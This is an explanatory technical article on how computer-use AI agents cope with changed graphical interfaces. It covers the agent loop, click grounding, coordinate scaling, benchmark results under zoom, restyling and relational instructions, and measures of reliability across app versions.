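# Reliability of computer-use agents when graphical interfaces change

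## How a computer-use agent works and what can change on its screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by clicking, typing and scrolling. Its main component is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use these agents to fill in forms, test websites and do office work in programs designed for humans. The actions available to an agent depend on what is on the screen, which varies. Developers redesign pages, dialogs open without warning, and two people who use the same program see different files, messages and settings. An interface change is any difference in appearance, layout, workflow, content or timing between the interface an agent is using and the ones its developers trained or tested it on.

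Leading agents now do well on OSWorld-Verified, the standard desktop test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The question is how far that success carries over to other interfaces.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a dentist appointment to a web calendar for 3 p.m. on Thursday. The model interacts with the calendar only through a surrounding program, the harness, which takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request. The model replies with the next step in a fixed format, such as a left click on the "New event" button, 1130 pixels from the left edge and 92 from the top. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, which shows an open form. The agent repeats this cycle to fill in the title, date and time and press "Save". Anthropic's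 *Computer use tool*, the developer guide for its Claude models, calls this cycle the agent loop. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another action, or when the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

A model can be good at choosing the next step and poor at finding where to click, or the reverse. Researchers use "grounding" to mean finding the place on the screen that an instruction refers to. The result is usually a pair of coordinates, which may need conversion before the mouse moves. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026), for example, places its clicks on a 1000 by 1000 grid, and the harness rescales them to a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, so grid point (883, 115) becomes pixel (1130, 92). Because the command contains a position, not the name of a button or other element, the click goes to whatever is at that position when it arrives.

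Because every round trip to the model takes time, both Anthropic's tool and the one in OpenAI's *Computer use* guide allow several actions in one reply, such as clicking the title field, typing "Dentist" and taking a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, since typed text goes wherever the previous click put the cursor. But this rule only catches actions that the harness could not perform. The harness reports a click on the wrong field as a success, so the text is then typed in the wrong place. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests a standing instruction to examine a new screenshot after each step.

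A verifier is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, in this case whether the appointment is in the calendar. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small apps for testing agents, including a calendar, with a verifier that compares the app's stored data with the intended result. An agent fails this check if it adds the appointment but also deletes another event, or if it fills in the form and reports success without pressing "Save".

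### What the agent receives and what it can do

A screenshot-only agent receives only an image of the screen. Other agents get the screen in a different form, or in several forms at once. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents in professional software with plain screenshots, marked screenshots and accessibility trees. The marks are labels drawn over each control, a technique called Set-of-Marks, and they let a model answer with a label instead of a position. An accessibility tree is a text description of the controls on a screen, produced by the browser or operating system, with each control's name, location and state. The calendar's button might appear in it as the line "button 'New event', reference 4". On the web, an agent can also work with the HTML elements from which the browser draws the page.

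Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the guide to a companion tool for web pages, advises developers to favour clicks on a reference from the tree over clicks on coordinates, because the reference still works after the page shifts. The reference expires when the tab moves to another page or the page's structure changes materially. Anthropic says that interfaces a program paints directly onto a canvas, remote desktops, embedded video and frames from another site have no useful entry in the tree, so Claude has to use screenshots and coordinates for them. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science work, supplies both the screenshot and the tree in its main experiments to make grounding more precise.

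The actions vary less. Claude's desktop tool has 17 commands, mostly clicks, drags, scrolling and keystrokes, but also a pause of up to 300 seconds and a zoom that returns part of the screen at full resolution. *ProSoftArena* has 13 mouse and keyboard actions, plus WAIT, DONE and FAIL, which let an agent wait for a slow program, declare the task finished or declare it impossible.

The model can also write a short program instead of issuing single clicks. OpenAI recommends this for GPT-6 Astra, whose code can move the mouse or control the browser through a software library, with loops and conditions in a single call. *HybridCUA* (2026) puts mouse actions and shell commands into one command-line format, and its agent receives a command's text output along with the next screenshot. Using code reduces round trips, but more actions happen between screenshots, which is presumably why OpenAI tells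 developers to return a new image after a short group of actions.

### The loop as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. In the notation of *Lost in Recovery* (2026), with the user's request written in, the agent's choice at step $t$ is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

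The symbol $s_t$ is the complete state of the computer, and the observation $o_t$ is the part of that state the agent receives. The function $\Omega$ maps the state to the observation; for a screenshot-only agent, this means taking a screenshot. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers learned in training. Given the request $q$ and all observations and actions so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and $a_t$ is the action drawn. The function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probabilities of the next state after the agent acts.

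A trajectory is the recorded sequence of screens and actions in one full attempt. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an evaluator scores the whole trajectory between 0 and 1. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) uses a stricter reward of either 0 or 1, given only at the end.

The calendar task is only "partially observable" because a screenshot may not show whether the server has saved the appointment, what lies further down the page, or which window will receive the next keystroke. The policy therefore takes the whole history as its input. In practice, the history has to fit within a limited number of tokens, the units in which a model's input is counted. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, and its guide describes ways to discard old screenshots in long tasks.

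The formula also measures time in steps rather than seconds. The state moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ when the agent acts, as if nothing changed between actions. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* treats the computer as "mostly-deterministic", which is a fair description of a virtual machine with no other activity. But a calendar in daily use may synchronise with a phone or show a reminder in the seconds the model takes to reply, so that the agent clicks on a screen that no longer matches its last screenshot.

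### Training and distribution shift

Behaviour cloning is the simpler of the two main ways to train such a model. People or an existing agent complete tasks while software records the trajectories, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces the recorded action for each recorded screen. Once the recordings exist, training doesn't need a working copy of the application. However, the recordings cover only the screens that the demonstrators visited. If all of them went well, the model has no example of how to recover from a mistake, such as opening the wrong month.

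In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. *SCALECUA* trains a screenshot-only agent this way. The model can find its own route, which helps because, as Ullrich and colleagues point out, many sequences of actions reach the same goal and rewarding the model for copying one of them is too restrictive. However, the developer has to provide a verifier that makes few mistakes and an environment (the software and its starting state) that can be run and reset repeatedly. If the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end of a thirty-click run, it also doesn't show which click went wrong.

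Either method can leave an agent exposed to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Ullrich and colleagues write $A_1$ for one version of an app, with its fonts, colours and content fixed, and note that an agent in use encounters a mixture of $A_1$, $A_2$ and further versions. If a model trained on $A_1$ has learned that a button labelled "New event" opens the form, $A_2$ should cause little trouble. A model that has instead learned to click a blue rectangle at the top right may fail when the colour scheme changes. Both models could have the same success rate (the share of attempts in which the verifier finds the task completed) on $A_1$.

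### Why agents work from screenshots

People automated graphical software long before language models could operate it. Testers of web applications use record-and-replay tools, which store a person's clicks and keystrokes and repeat them on the next version of the program. The tools find each control through a locator, such as an identifier in the page's code or the control's place in the page's structure. *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, a master's thesis by Hammoudi (2016), examined how long such recordings last across 453 versions of eight web applications. Hammoudi recorded tests on an early version of each application and ran them on later versions, noting the cause of every breakage and repairing the tests before continuing. Of the 1,065 breakages, 73.62% involved locators. In one example, a test stops because a text field's identifier changes from "FullName"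 to "Name", a change that a visitor to the page would not notice.

Those were open-source applications from a decade ago. In *Who's to Blame?* (2025), Zhang, Yao and colleagues repeated the exercise on live commercial and public websites. They turned recordings from mid-2023 into one test for each of 120 sites, and by late 2024 all 120 tests failed. The team repaired every test, but about six months later 98 of them (81.7%) had broken again. The rate is probably lower for short scripts, because the team had picked the longest test for each site and longer tests have more places to break. All 98 failures had the same kinds of causes that the team had found in the first round of repairs. Small incidental changes to the interface or its code accounted for 50 of them, and fragile locators for another 24.

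A renamed identifier cannot break a screenshot-only agent, because the agent never uses it. Screenshots also let an agent operate programs that accept too few commands from other software, or none. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, say the main appeal of graphical control is that it reaches old and proprietary software without a purpose-built connection. They also say that the effect of a click then depends on which window has focus, on timing and layout, on passing notifications and on state that the screen does not show. A screenshot-only agent thus depends on how the page looks rather than on its code, though this does not establish how many failures the screenshots themselves cause.

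### Five kinds of interface change

The changes that an agent may meet fall into five kinds.

| Kind | What differs | Example in the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Colours, fonts or icons, with every control in its old place | The user switches to a dark theme |
| Layout and workflow | The position of controls, or the steps that a task requires | "New event" moves into a menu, and the form now has two pages |
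| Content and user data | The text, records and settings on display | Thursday is already full of meetings, or the labels are in German |
| Interruptions | Something new demands attention or covers the task | A reminder opens on top of the "Save" button |
| Timing | The moment at which things appear, respond or expire | The list of free hours loads two seconds after the form |

Scripted tests ran into four of the five. Of Zhang and colleagues' 120 tests, 30 no longer matched the site's workflow, 42 contained outdated data, such as fixed dates, and another 24 acted before the page was ready. Pop-ups from the site itself stopped 8, but this count excludes most cookie notices because the team dismissed them automatically before each test. Hammoudi attributed 4.98% of breakages to pop-up boxes, 3.57% to page reloading and 2.63% to changes in the length of user sessions. Neither study has a category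 for colour or typeface. A script that finds a button by its identifier works the same whatever the button's colour, but a change in appearance can affect a screenshot-only agent, which finds controls by how they look.

These kinds of change often occur together. A redesign tends to alter appearance and layout in one release, and a reminder that opens while the model is computing its reply is both an interruption and a timing problem. But they affect different parts of the loop. A new theme or a moved button makes grounding harder, while a changed workflow can make the plan fail even if every click lands where it should. A late-loading list makes the last screenshot out of date. To find out which kind of change caused a failure, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others fixed. *OpenApps* allows this for appearance and content. Ullrich and colleagues can give the calendar a dark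 theme, a hard-to-read script typeface or German text, one variation at a time, while the underlying program stays the same.

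## Finding the right control on a changed screenshot

An agent that has decided to press "Save" still has to find the button on the screenshot. Researchers can test this step alone by giving a model one screenshot and one instruction, then checking whether the point it returns lies inside the right control. The test involves no planning, waiting or recovery, so every miss is a grounding failure. For the same reason, a good score does not show that an agent can finish a task, and a redesign that changes a whole workflow needs other tests.

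### From pixels to a pair of numbers

The first component of a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) is an image encoder. It cuts the screenshot into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch or small block of patches into a visual token, a list of numbers that describes what the square contains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, produces one visual token for every 28 by 28 pixels, so its software first resizes the screenshot so that both sides are multiples of 28. A screenshot of 1280 by 800 pixels becomes 1288 by 812, which gives a grid of 46 by 29, or 1,334 tokens. Each token also carries a code for its row and column, because the model would otherwise have no information about how the squares were arranged.

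The visual tokens enter the language model together with the instruction. The model uses attention, a calculation that combines information across tokens, to connect the word "Save" with the tokens that show the button. If the button's centre is at (900, 600) on the screen, it is at (906, 609) in the resized image, which falls in column 33 and row 22 of the grid. Most models then write the position as text, one digit at a time, and the harness scales the numbers back to the real screen.

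Nothing in the image gives the coordinates of a cell, so the model has to learn the conversion from examples. The usual training loss treats the digits like any other text. If the right answer is 900, then "899" has three wrong digits although it is one pixel away, while "100" has one wrong digit although it is 800 pixels away. *V2P* (2025) argues that this treatment limits precision. To help with this, *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* (2025) adds tokens that give the coordinates at regular intervals, like the marks on a ruler, so the model can start from a nearby mark and adjust. The gains were particularly large on screens with a higher resolution than those in training.

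Each model accepts a limited number of pixels, so a large screenshot may be shrunk before the model processes it. *GUI-Lens* (2026), which presents a method for cropping in on the target in stages, lists the default limits of several models. A 4K screenshot (3840 by 2160) has 8.3 million pixels. GPT-5.5 accepts 10.24 million, so it can process the screenshot at full resolution. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts a long edge of 2,000 pixels, which reduces a 20-pixel icon to about 10 pixels. Gemma-4-31B accepts about 0.65 million pixels, which would reduce the same icon to less than 6.

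The harness also has to account for the size of the image the coordinates refer to. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) found that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shrink large screenshots without notifying the caller and return coordinates for the smaller image. If a service reduces a 3840-pixel-wide screenshot to 1024, the harness must multiply every coordinate by 3.75, or an evaluator will count correct answers as misses. On one high-resolution benchmark, Jahin and Parvez had to rescale 1,297 of 1,581 predictions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 1,500 from GPT-5.

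A mismatch in units causes similar errors. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked models for pixel positions on screenshots of 1024 by 768, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a grid from 0 to 1000. The centre of the screen is (500, 500) on that grid and (512, 384) in pixels, so a harness that treats the grid coordinates as pixels clicks 116 pixels too low. Converting the answers to pixels raised Gemini's score from 3.1% to 78.1% and Qwen3.8 Max's from 2.8% to 55.4%. These errors come from how the model and harness exchange coordinates, but an interface change can still trigger them. An agent that worked on a laptop may start missing its targets on a larger monitor because its screenshots are now large enough that the service shrinks them.

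### Choosing a region instead of writing digits

Some models skip the digits. In *GUI-Actor* (2025), the model writes a special marker where the coordinates would go, and an added network compares that marker with every visual token. In simplified form, the weight on patch $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(h \cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(h \cdot v_j)},$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers for the marker, $v_i$ the one for the patch, and $M$ the number of patches. The weights add up to 1 and form a map over the screen, with the target at its peak. When several regions score highly, a separate checking model picks the one that best fits the instruction. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) drops the added network and trains the attention that the model already has, first to select the patches and then to find the click point within them. Attention maps have weaknesses of their own. According to *V2P*, the weight often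 leaks into the background or spreads too evenly across the control, so its training pushes the map down outside the target and up at the centre.

On ScreenSpot, an older benchmark of phone, desktop and web screenshots, a 7-billion-parameter GUI-Actor with its checking model scored 89.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL with ruler tokens scored 87.7%. These scores are too close to favour either approach. In principle, a region method should have less trouble when a page moves, because it selects a patch of the screenshot and doesn't have to learn to convert a location into coordinates. ScreenSpot cannot test this because its screenshots never change.

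### The same button at 70% zoom

Suppose the calendar's user zooms the browser out to 70% and the page does not reflow, so that everything shrinks towards the top left corner. The "Save" button moves from (900, 600) to (630, 420). A model whose training has tied the button to its old position still clicks at (900, 600), and misses the new centre by

$$\sqrt{(900-630)^2 + (600-420)^2} = \sqrt{270^2 + 180^2} \approx 325 \text{ pixels}.$$

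A click on a control's old centre misses the new centre by 0.3 times the control's original distance from the top-left corner. A button of 120 by 40 pixels centred at (60, 30) moves only 20 pixels, so a click on its old centre still lands on it. A model that relied on fixed positions would therefore do well at the top left of the page and fail towards the bottom right.

The zoom also makes the task harder for a model that finds the button by its appearance. A button of 120 by 40 pixels shrinks to 84 by 28, about half the area, and covers roughly three visual tokens instead of six. A click 18 pixels above the center would hit the original button but miss the smaller one. Most real pages also reflow at 70% zoom, which moves controls in less regular ways.

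### Changing the page and the instruction separately

Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, ran this experiment on saved web pages in April 2026, together with other changes to the page and to the instruction. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites whose archived pages a browser can edit and draw again. Each page has four versions:

- The original version is the saved page as it was.
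- The style version has a random visual theme and a shuffled order of buttons.
- The zoom version shows the page at 70%.
- The small-text version cuts fonts to 80% of their size, though not below 11 pixels, and keeps the layout.

Each step also has two instructions. A direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational instruction locates it relative to a nearby element ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). Relational instructions are useful when several controls share a name. If every appointment in a list has a "Delete" button, only the position next to "Dentist" identifies the right one. The team reviewed every step by hand and kept it only if the target's outline was correct and the instruction unambiguous in all four versions. They tested every model with and without having it write out its reasoning first.

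The three models share a base, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and differ only in their later training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B adds training on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, by imitation and by learning from preferred and rejected answers. GTA1-7B starts from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and adds reinforcement learning that rewards clicks on the target. All three score between 88% and 93% on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of 1,272 ordinary phone, desktop and web targets.

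The hit rate is the share of predicted points that fall inside the target's outline. To compare two versions of a page, Wang and colleagues pair each prediction on the original with the prediction for the same step on the changed page. Let $b$ be the number of hits that became misses, $c$ the number of misses that became hits, and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{net change} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

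The last quantity is the McNemar test statistic, which ignores pairs with the same result on both pages. If a change to the page has no systematic effect, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and $\chi^2$ exceeds 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time. For fewer than 25 flips, the team used an exact calculation. Suppose that, among 390 pairs, 30 hits turn into misses and 10 misses turn into hits. The flip rate is 10.3%, the net loss is 5.1 percentage points and $\chi^2$ is 9.0, a clear effect. If 21 hits turn into misses and 19 misses turn into hits, the flip rate is the same, but the net loss is 0.5 percentage points and $\chi^2$ is 0.03.

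### What the changes did

Relational instructions lowered hit rates far more than any change to the page did. The table gives these rates in percent, averaged over answers with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
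| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

On the unchanged page, using relational instructions instead of direct ones lowered GTA1's score by 27 points, Qwen2.5-VL's by 42 and UI-TARS-1.5's by 56. Zooming the page lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Wang and colleagues say zoom had the strongest effect on relational instructions, which is true for GTA1 and Qwen2.5-VL, but UI-TARS-1.5 lost slightly more on direct ones.

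The next table pools results across the three models, both kinds of instruction and both reasoning modes, giving 4,680 pairs for each change and 12 separate McNemar tests.

| Change to the page | Hits that became misses | Misses that became hits | Flip rate | Net loss | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| New style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
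| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

The new style changed the outcome of almost as many predictions as the zoom did, but the gains nearly cancelled the losses. A new theme could therefore break a task that someone runs every day, even though an evaluator who compared only average scores would conclude that it was harmless.

Some of these flips may have nothing to do with the page, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Wang and colleagues report no repeat run on the unchanged pages that would show how often this happens. Their two result tables give slightly different averages for the same untrained UI-TARS-1.5 on the original pages, 63.0% and 63.3%. Averages this close can still hide many individual flips, as the style results show.

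### Why the models missed

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models store absolute positions at a fixed scale, because some clicks on the shrunken pages landed on whatever element now stood where the target used to be. Stored positions probably explain only some of the misses. A model that depended on them would miss nearly everything outside the top left of a page shrunk to 70%, but these models hit the target 84 to 89% of the time with direct instructions. The shuffled buttons in the style version should also have hurt such a model badly, but the net loss there was 1.2 points.

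The zoom moves the target, makes it smaller and shrinks its text all at once. The small-text version had little net effect, which is evidence against legibility as the main cause, although it shrank the text less than the zoom did. Target size is harder to rule out, because models in Sacco and colleagues' tests were on average 10.7 points more accurate on the largest quarter of targets than on the smallest quarter. Either enlarging the page or moving it without shrinking it would help to separate the effects of position and size, but GUI-Perturbed does neither. It also cannot separate the effect of the new theme from that of the new button order, because the style version applies both.

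Wang and colleagues list several possible causes for the relational failures: an image encoder that does not represent layout explicitly, a weak position code, a lack of suitable examples, and a training loss that rewards the right digits but not an understanding of how controls are arranged. They say they cannot distinguish between these causes from their experiments. They also report no human score, so it is unclear how many relational instructions a person would get right.

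The effect of written reasoning varies by model. It narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49, which suggests that the model had failed to use necessary information in the image. But reasoning lowered GTA1's hit rate in every condition, perhaps because its training had rewarded answers containing only coordinates. Among newer models tested on PointerBench, a small amount of reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 67.5% to 77.3% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 68.7% to 66.9%. A larger allowance raised Sonnet to 72.2% but barely improved Sol's score.

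The interface training that produced UI-TARS-1.5 improved accuracy on direct instructions but lowered it on relational ones from 45% to 35%. The reinforcement learning that then produced GTA1 raised relational accuracy to 66%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that rewarding successful clicks teaches layout better than imitation does. However, the comparison has only one model at each stage, and GTA1's training also used different data and a different output format, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

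### Training on varied pages

Wang and colleagues then tried to repair UI-TARS-1.5 by training it on pages changed in the same ways. They borrowed the idea from domain randomisation, a robotics method that trains a model on many irrelevant variations so that it learns to ignore them. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction. A weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$. They used a rank of 8, which means $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows. The number of trained parameters was 0.042% of the number in the model.

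Four training sets contained altered pages: 6,500 examples of new styles, 6,500 of zoomed pages and smaller text, 6,500 of everything combined, and about 25,000 of everything combined. A control set contained 25,000 ordinary examples from five public collections. None of the runs helped on average. The hit rate on unchanged pages was 63.3% before training, 63.1% after each of the smaller runs, 62.9% after one pass through either large set, and 61.4% after three passes through the large set of altered pages. More importantly, training did not fix the weakness on zoomed pages. Zoom lowered the hit rate on direct instructions by 5.6 points before training and by 5.5 to 5.9 points afterwards, even for models trained on zoomed pages.

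Accuracy fell further in individual conditions. In one comparison on zoomed pages with direct instructions, it fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, and on the desktop part of ScreenSpot-v2 it fell by about 6 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to more training data, which they think made the model forget earlier skills and memorise quirks of the altered pages. But the run with the clearest damage also repeated its data three times, and a single pass over the same number of examples did much less harm, so repetition may have been more of a problem than the amount of data.

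A small correction using rank-8 LoRA did not make one 7-billion-parameter model robust to zoom. This form of training is light and takes little compute, and the base model had already seen millions of interface examples. The researchers do not claim that training cannot solve the problem, and the experiment leaves open what fuller training or reinforcement learning on varied interfaces would do.

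### Other descriptions of the same control

A user or a planning model can describe one control in many ways, and a redesign may invalidate the description that worked best. *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* (Jandial, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of description matters. Its GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark contains 100 Windows screenshots with one target each, chosen partly because it is easy to confuse with its neighbours. GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered descriptions based on appearance, position and surroundings, and people reviewed the results, leaving 1,712 descriptions, or about 17 per target.

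The benchmark measures consistency as well as accuracy. For the $K$ instructions that describe one control, let $c_k$ be the point predicted for instruction $k$, $\bar{c}$ the average of these points, and $D$ the diagonal of the control. The mean distance is

$$d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert c_k - \bar{c}\rVert}{D}.$$

A second score uses the largest distance instead of the average. Both scores can look good for a model that clicks the same wrong place every time, so the share of points outside the target is easier to interpret.

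Of the 12 models, OpenAI's Operator, an agent from January 2025, had the lowest miss rate, 13.5%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B missed 20.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 41.2% and Jedi-7B 77.4%. Jedi-7B had scored higher than Operator (39.5% versus 36.6%) on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software with one instruction per target, so a higher score there did not mean a model found targets more reliably when their descriptions varied. Two 3-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning missed about 27% of the time, less often than the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This is consistent with the GTA1 result, though the same caveat about differences in data applies.

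Rewording an instruction without changing what it described reduced accuracy much less. Jandial and colleagues took the clearest instruction for each target and introduced spelling mistakes, paraphrases and synonyms, such as "press" for "click". Operator then missed 3.0% and UI-TARS-1.5 missed 2.5%. Their accuracy fell as descriptions became less specific, and was lowest when an instruction gave only a position.

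The same benchmark includes a test roughly comparable to the zoom test, in which the team pasted each screenshot as a smaller window onto a desktop background. Operator's miss rate rose from 13.5% to 33.1%, UI-TARS-1.5's from 20.6% to 38.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 41.2% to 73.1%. These losses are much larger than those in GUI-Perturbed. The pasted window is smaller, sits in a new place and has distracting surroundings, and the test doesn't separate their effects, but people move and resize windows every day. Cropping closely around the target did not help either. UI-TARS-1.5 missed more often on the crops (33.2%) than on the original screenshots, perhaps because the crops removed landmarks that the instructions mentioned.

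### What newer models change

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Scores on the ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark, which uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software, show how far the field has moved. When *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, the best model found 18.9% of the targets, and a search that narrowed the region step by step raised this to 48.1% without further training. In July 2026, the 27-billion-parameter model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reached 76.6% without zooming in, and 97.5% on ScreenSpot-v2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists ScreenSpot-Pro scores without tools of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Claude Mythos 5 (a version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards) and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. GTA1-7B, the strongest model in GUI-Perturbed, scores 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

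PointerBench, from October 2026, confirms the gap between general and specialised models on harder targets. Its 1,500 items include spreadsheet borders, single characters in a text and controls from 100 professional applications. Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2%, Claude Opus 5 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 77.7%, against 50.1% for GTA1-7B and 40.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It also has 60 instructions that describe a spreadsheet target by its position relative to something else. Fable 5 and Opus 5 got 98.3% of these right and Sol 96.7%, while UI-Venus-2-9B, a recent specialised model, got 3.0% of those that specify an offset. The best general models can clearly follow relative instructions on spreadsheets. Spreadsheets are a favourable case, though, because a model can work out that the target is cell C7 and then look for C7, whereas most web pages have no such labels.

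Jahin and Parvez report worse results on ordinary interfaces. Their 994 instructions come in pairs that share a screenshot but differ in the relation, such as "left of" and "right of", so that the correct target switches between two candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 hit the target 31% of the time and GPT-5 27%. Most misses landed on neither candidate. On 185 items that people had checked, Opus 4.7 clicked inside one of the two candidates only 62 times, and 60 of those clicks were on the right one. This suggests that the model has trouble locating controls rather than interpreting "left". When Jahin and Parvez drew numbered marks on the two candidates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, but Opus 4.7's rose only from 31% to 40%. The marks also showed where the two possible answers were, so the models no longer had to search for them.

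These low scores should be read with caution. On the real screenshots in the set, every model's accuracy was close to zero, including models that do well on other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 2.8% of these targets, compared with 45% with relational instructions in GUI-Perturbed. The tiny targets could explain such uniformly low scores, but so could a fault in the coordinates or annotations. The two studies also disagree about which direction models handle better. Most of Jahin and Parvez's models did better with "left" than with "right", while Wang and colleagues found the opposite.

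GUI-Perturbed tested no commercial agents, and there appears to be no published run of it on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or their contemporaries. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes a similar reduction in scale, but tests it during whole tasks. ScreenSpot-Pro and PointerBench show that the best models now find small controls well on a given screen, but neither benchmark measures how many of their answers would switch between right and wrong if that screen changed.

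PointerBench suggests that agents will still have trouble when a redesign replaces text with icons, such as the word "Save" with a picture of a disk. In its professional applications, Claude Fable 5 found 92.9% of text targets and 71.1% of icons, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 90.9% and 75.3%.

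## Redesigned pages, new versions and other users' screens

Suppose the web calendar gets a redesign, and the share of appointments that an agent adds correctly falls from 80% to 60%. The redesign may be the cause, but users may also have made harder requests that month or had more events in their calendars. To measure the effect of the redesign alone, an experimenter gives the agent the same requests and stored data on the old and new interfaces, then compares the success rates. The verifier has to work the same way on both, so it should check the stored data or the agent's answer rather than the appearance of the final page.

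Live websites rarely allow such a comparison, because the owner removes the old version and the data keeps changing. Researchers therefore build applications that can show the same data through several interfaces. These experiments cover whole tasks, unlike the grounding tests on single screenshots. During a task, an agent can recover from a missed click by trying again, but it can also click every button correctly and still fail because the new version needs an extra step.

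### Measuring reliability across versions

The simplest measure is the best-minus-worst gap. If $s_v$ is the agent's success rate on version $v$, the gap is

$$\Delta = \max_v s_v - \min_v s_v.$$

Ullrich and colleagues use two standard deviations instead. Every attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. The deviation within a version measures how much these scores vary when the agent repeats a task on one version, and the overall deviation pools the attempts on all versions. For scores of 0 and 1, apart from a small correction for the number of attempts, the formulas are

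$$\sigma_v = \sqrt{s_v(1-s_v)}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{all}} = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the success rate over all attempts.

For example, an agent tries one task ten times on each of three versions of the calendar. It succeeds nine times with the light theme, eight times in German and once with the dark theme. The standard deviations within the versions are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, an average of 0.33. Over all 30 attempts the success rate is 60%, so the overall standard deviation is 0.49. The gap between the best and worst versions is 80 percentage points. Someone who tested only the light theme would consider the agent fairly reliable.

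With equal numbers of attempts on each version, the two deviations are related by

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 = \text{average of } \sigma_v^2 + \text{average of } (s_v - \bar{s})^2.$$

In the example, 0.240 is the sum of 0.113 from luck within versions and 0.127 from differences between versions. The second term is never negative, so the overall deviation cannot be smaller than the average deviation within versions, and only the size of the gap between the two is informative.

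An agent that fails every attempt has a deviation and a gap of zero, so both measures make it look perfectly reliable unless the success rate is also reported. The gap also depends on only two versions, and it tends to grow as an experimenter adds versions, even if the agent is equally likely to succeed on all of them, because with more versions an extreme score is more likely to occur by chance.

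### Changes that leave the steps alone

In November 2025, Ullrich and colleagues published an experiment that tested seven agents in their six configurable apps. The agents attempted fifteen simple tasks of a few steps each, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, saving a place on a map or forwarding a message. The team ran the tasks on the default version of the apps, three variations in appearance and four in text, applying each to all six apps at once. This took more than 10,000 runs. The table gives the average success rate in percent over all tasks for five of the agents. UI-TARS-1.5-7B worked from screenshots only, while the other four also received the accessibility tree.

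| Variation | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78 | 75 | 41 | 21 | 8 |
| Dark theme | 81 | 69 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Black and white | 82 | 77 | 42 | 29 | 5 |
| Script typeface | 84 | 76 | 43 | 23 | 3 |
| German text | 79 | 82 | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Long descriptions | 82 | 78 | 19 | 12 | 14 |
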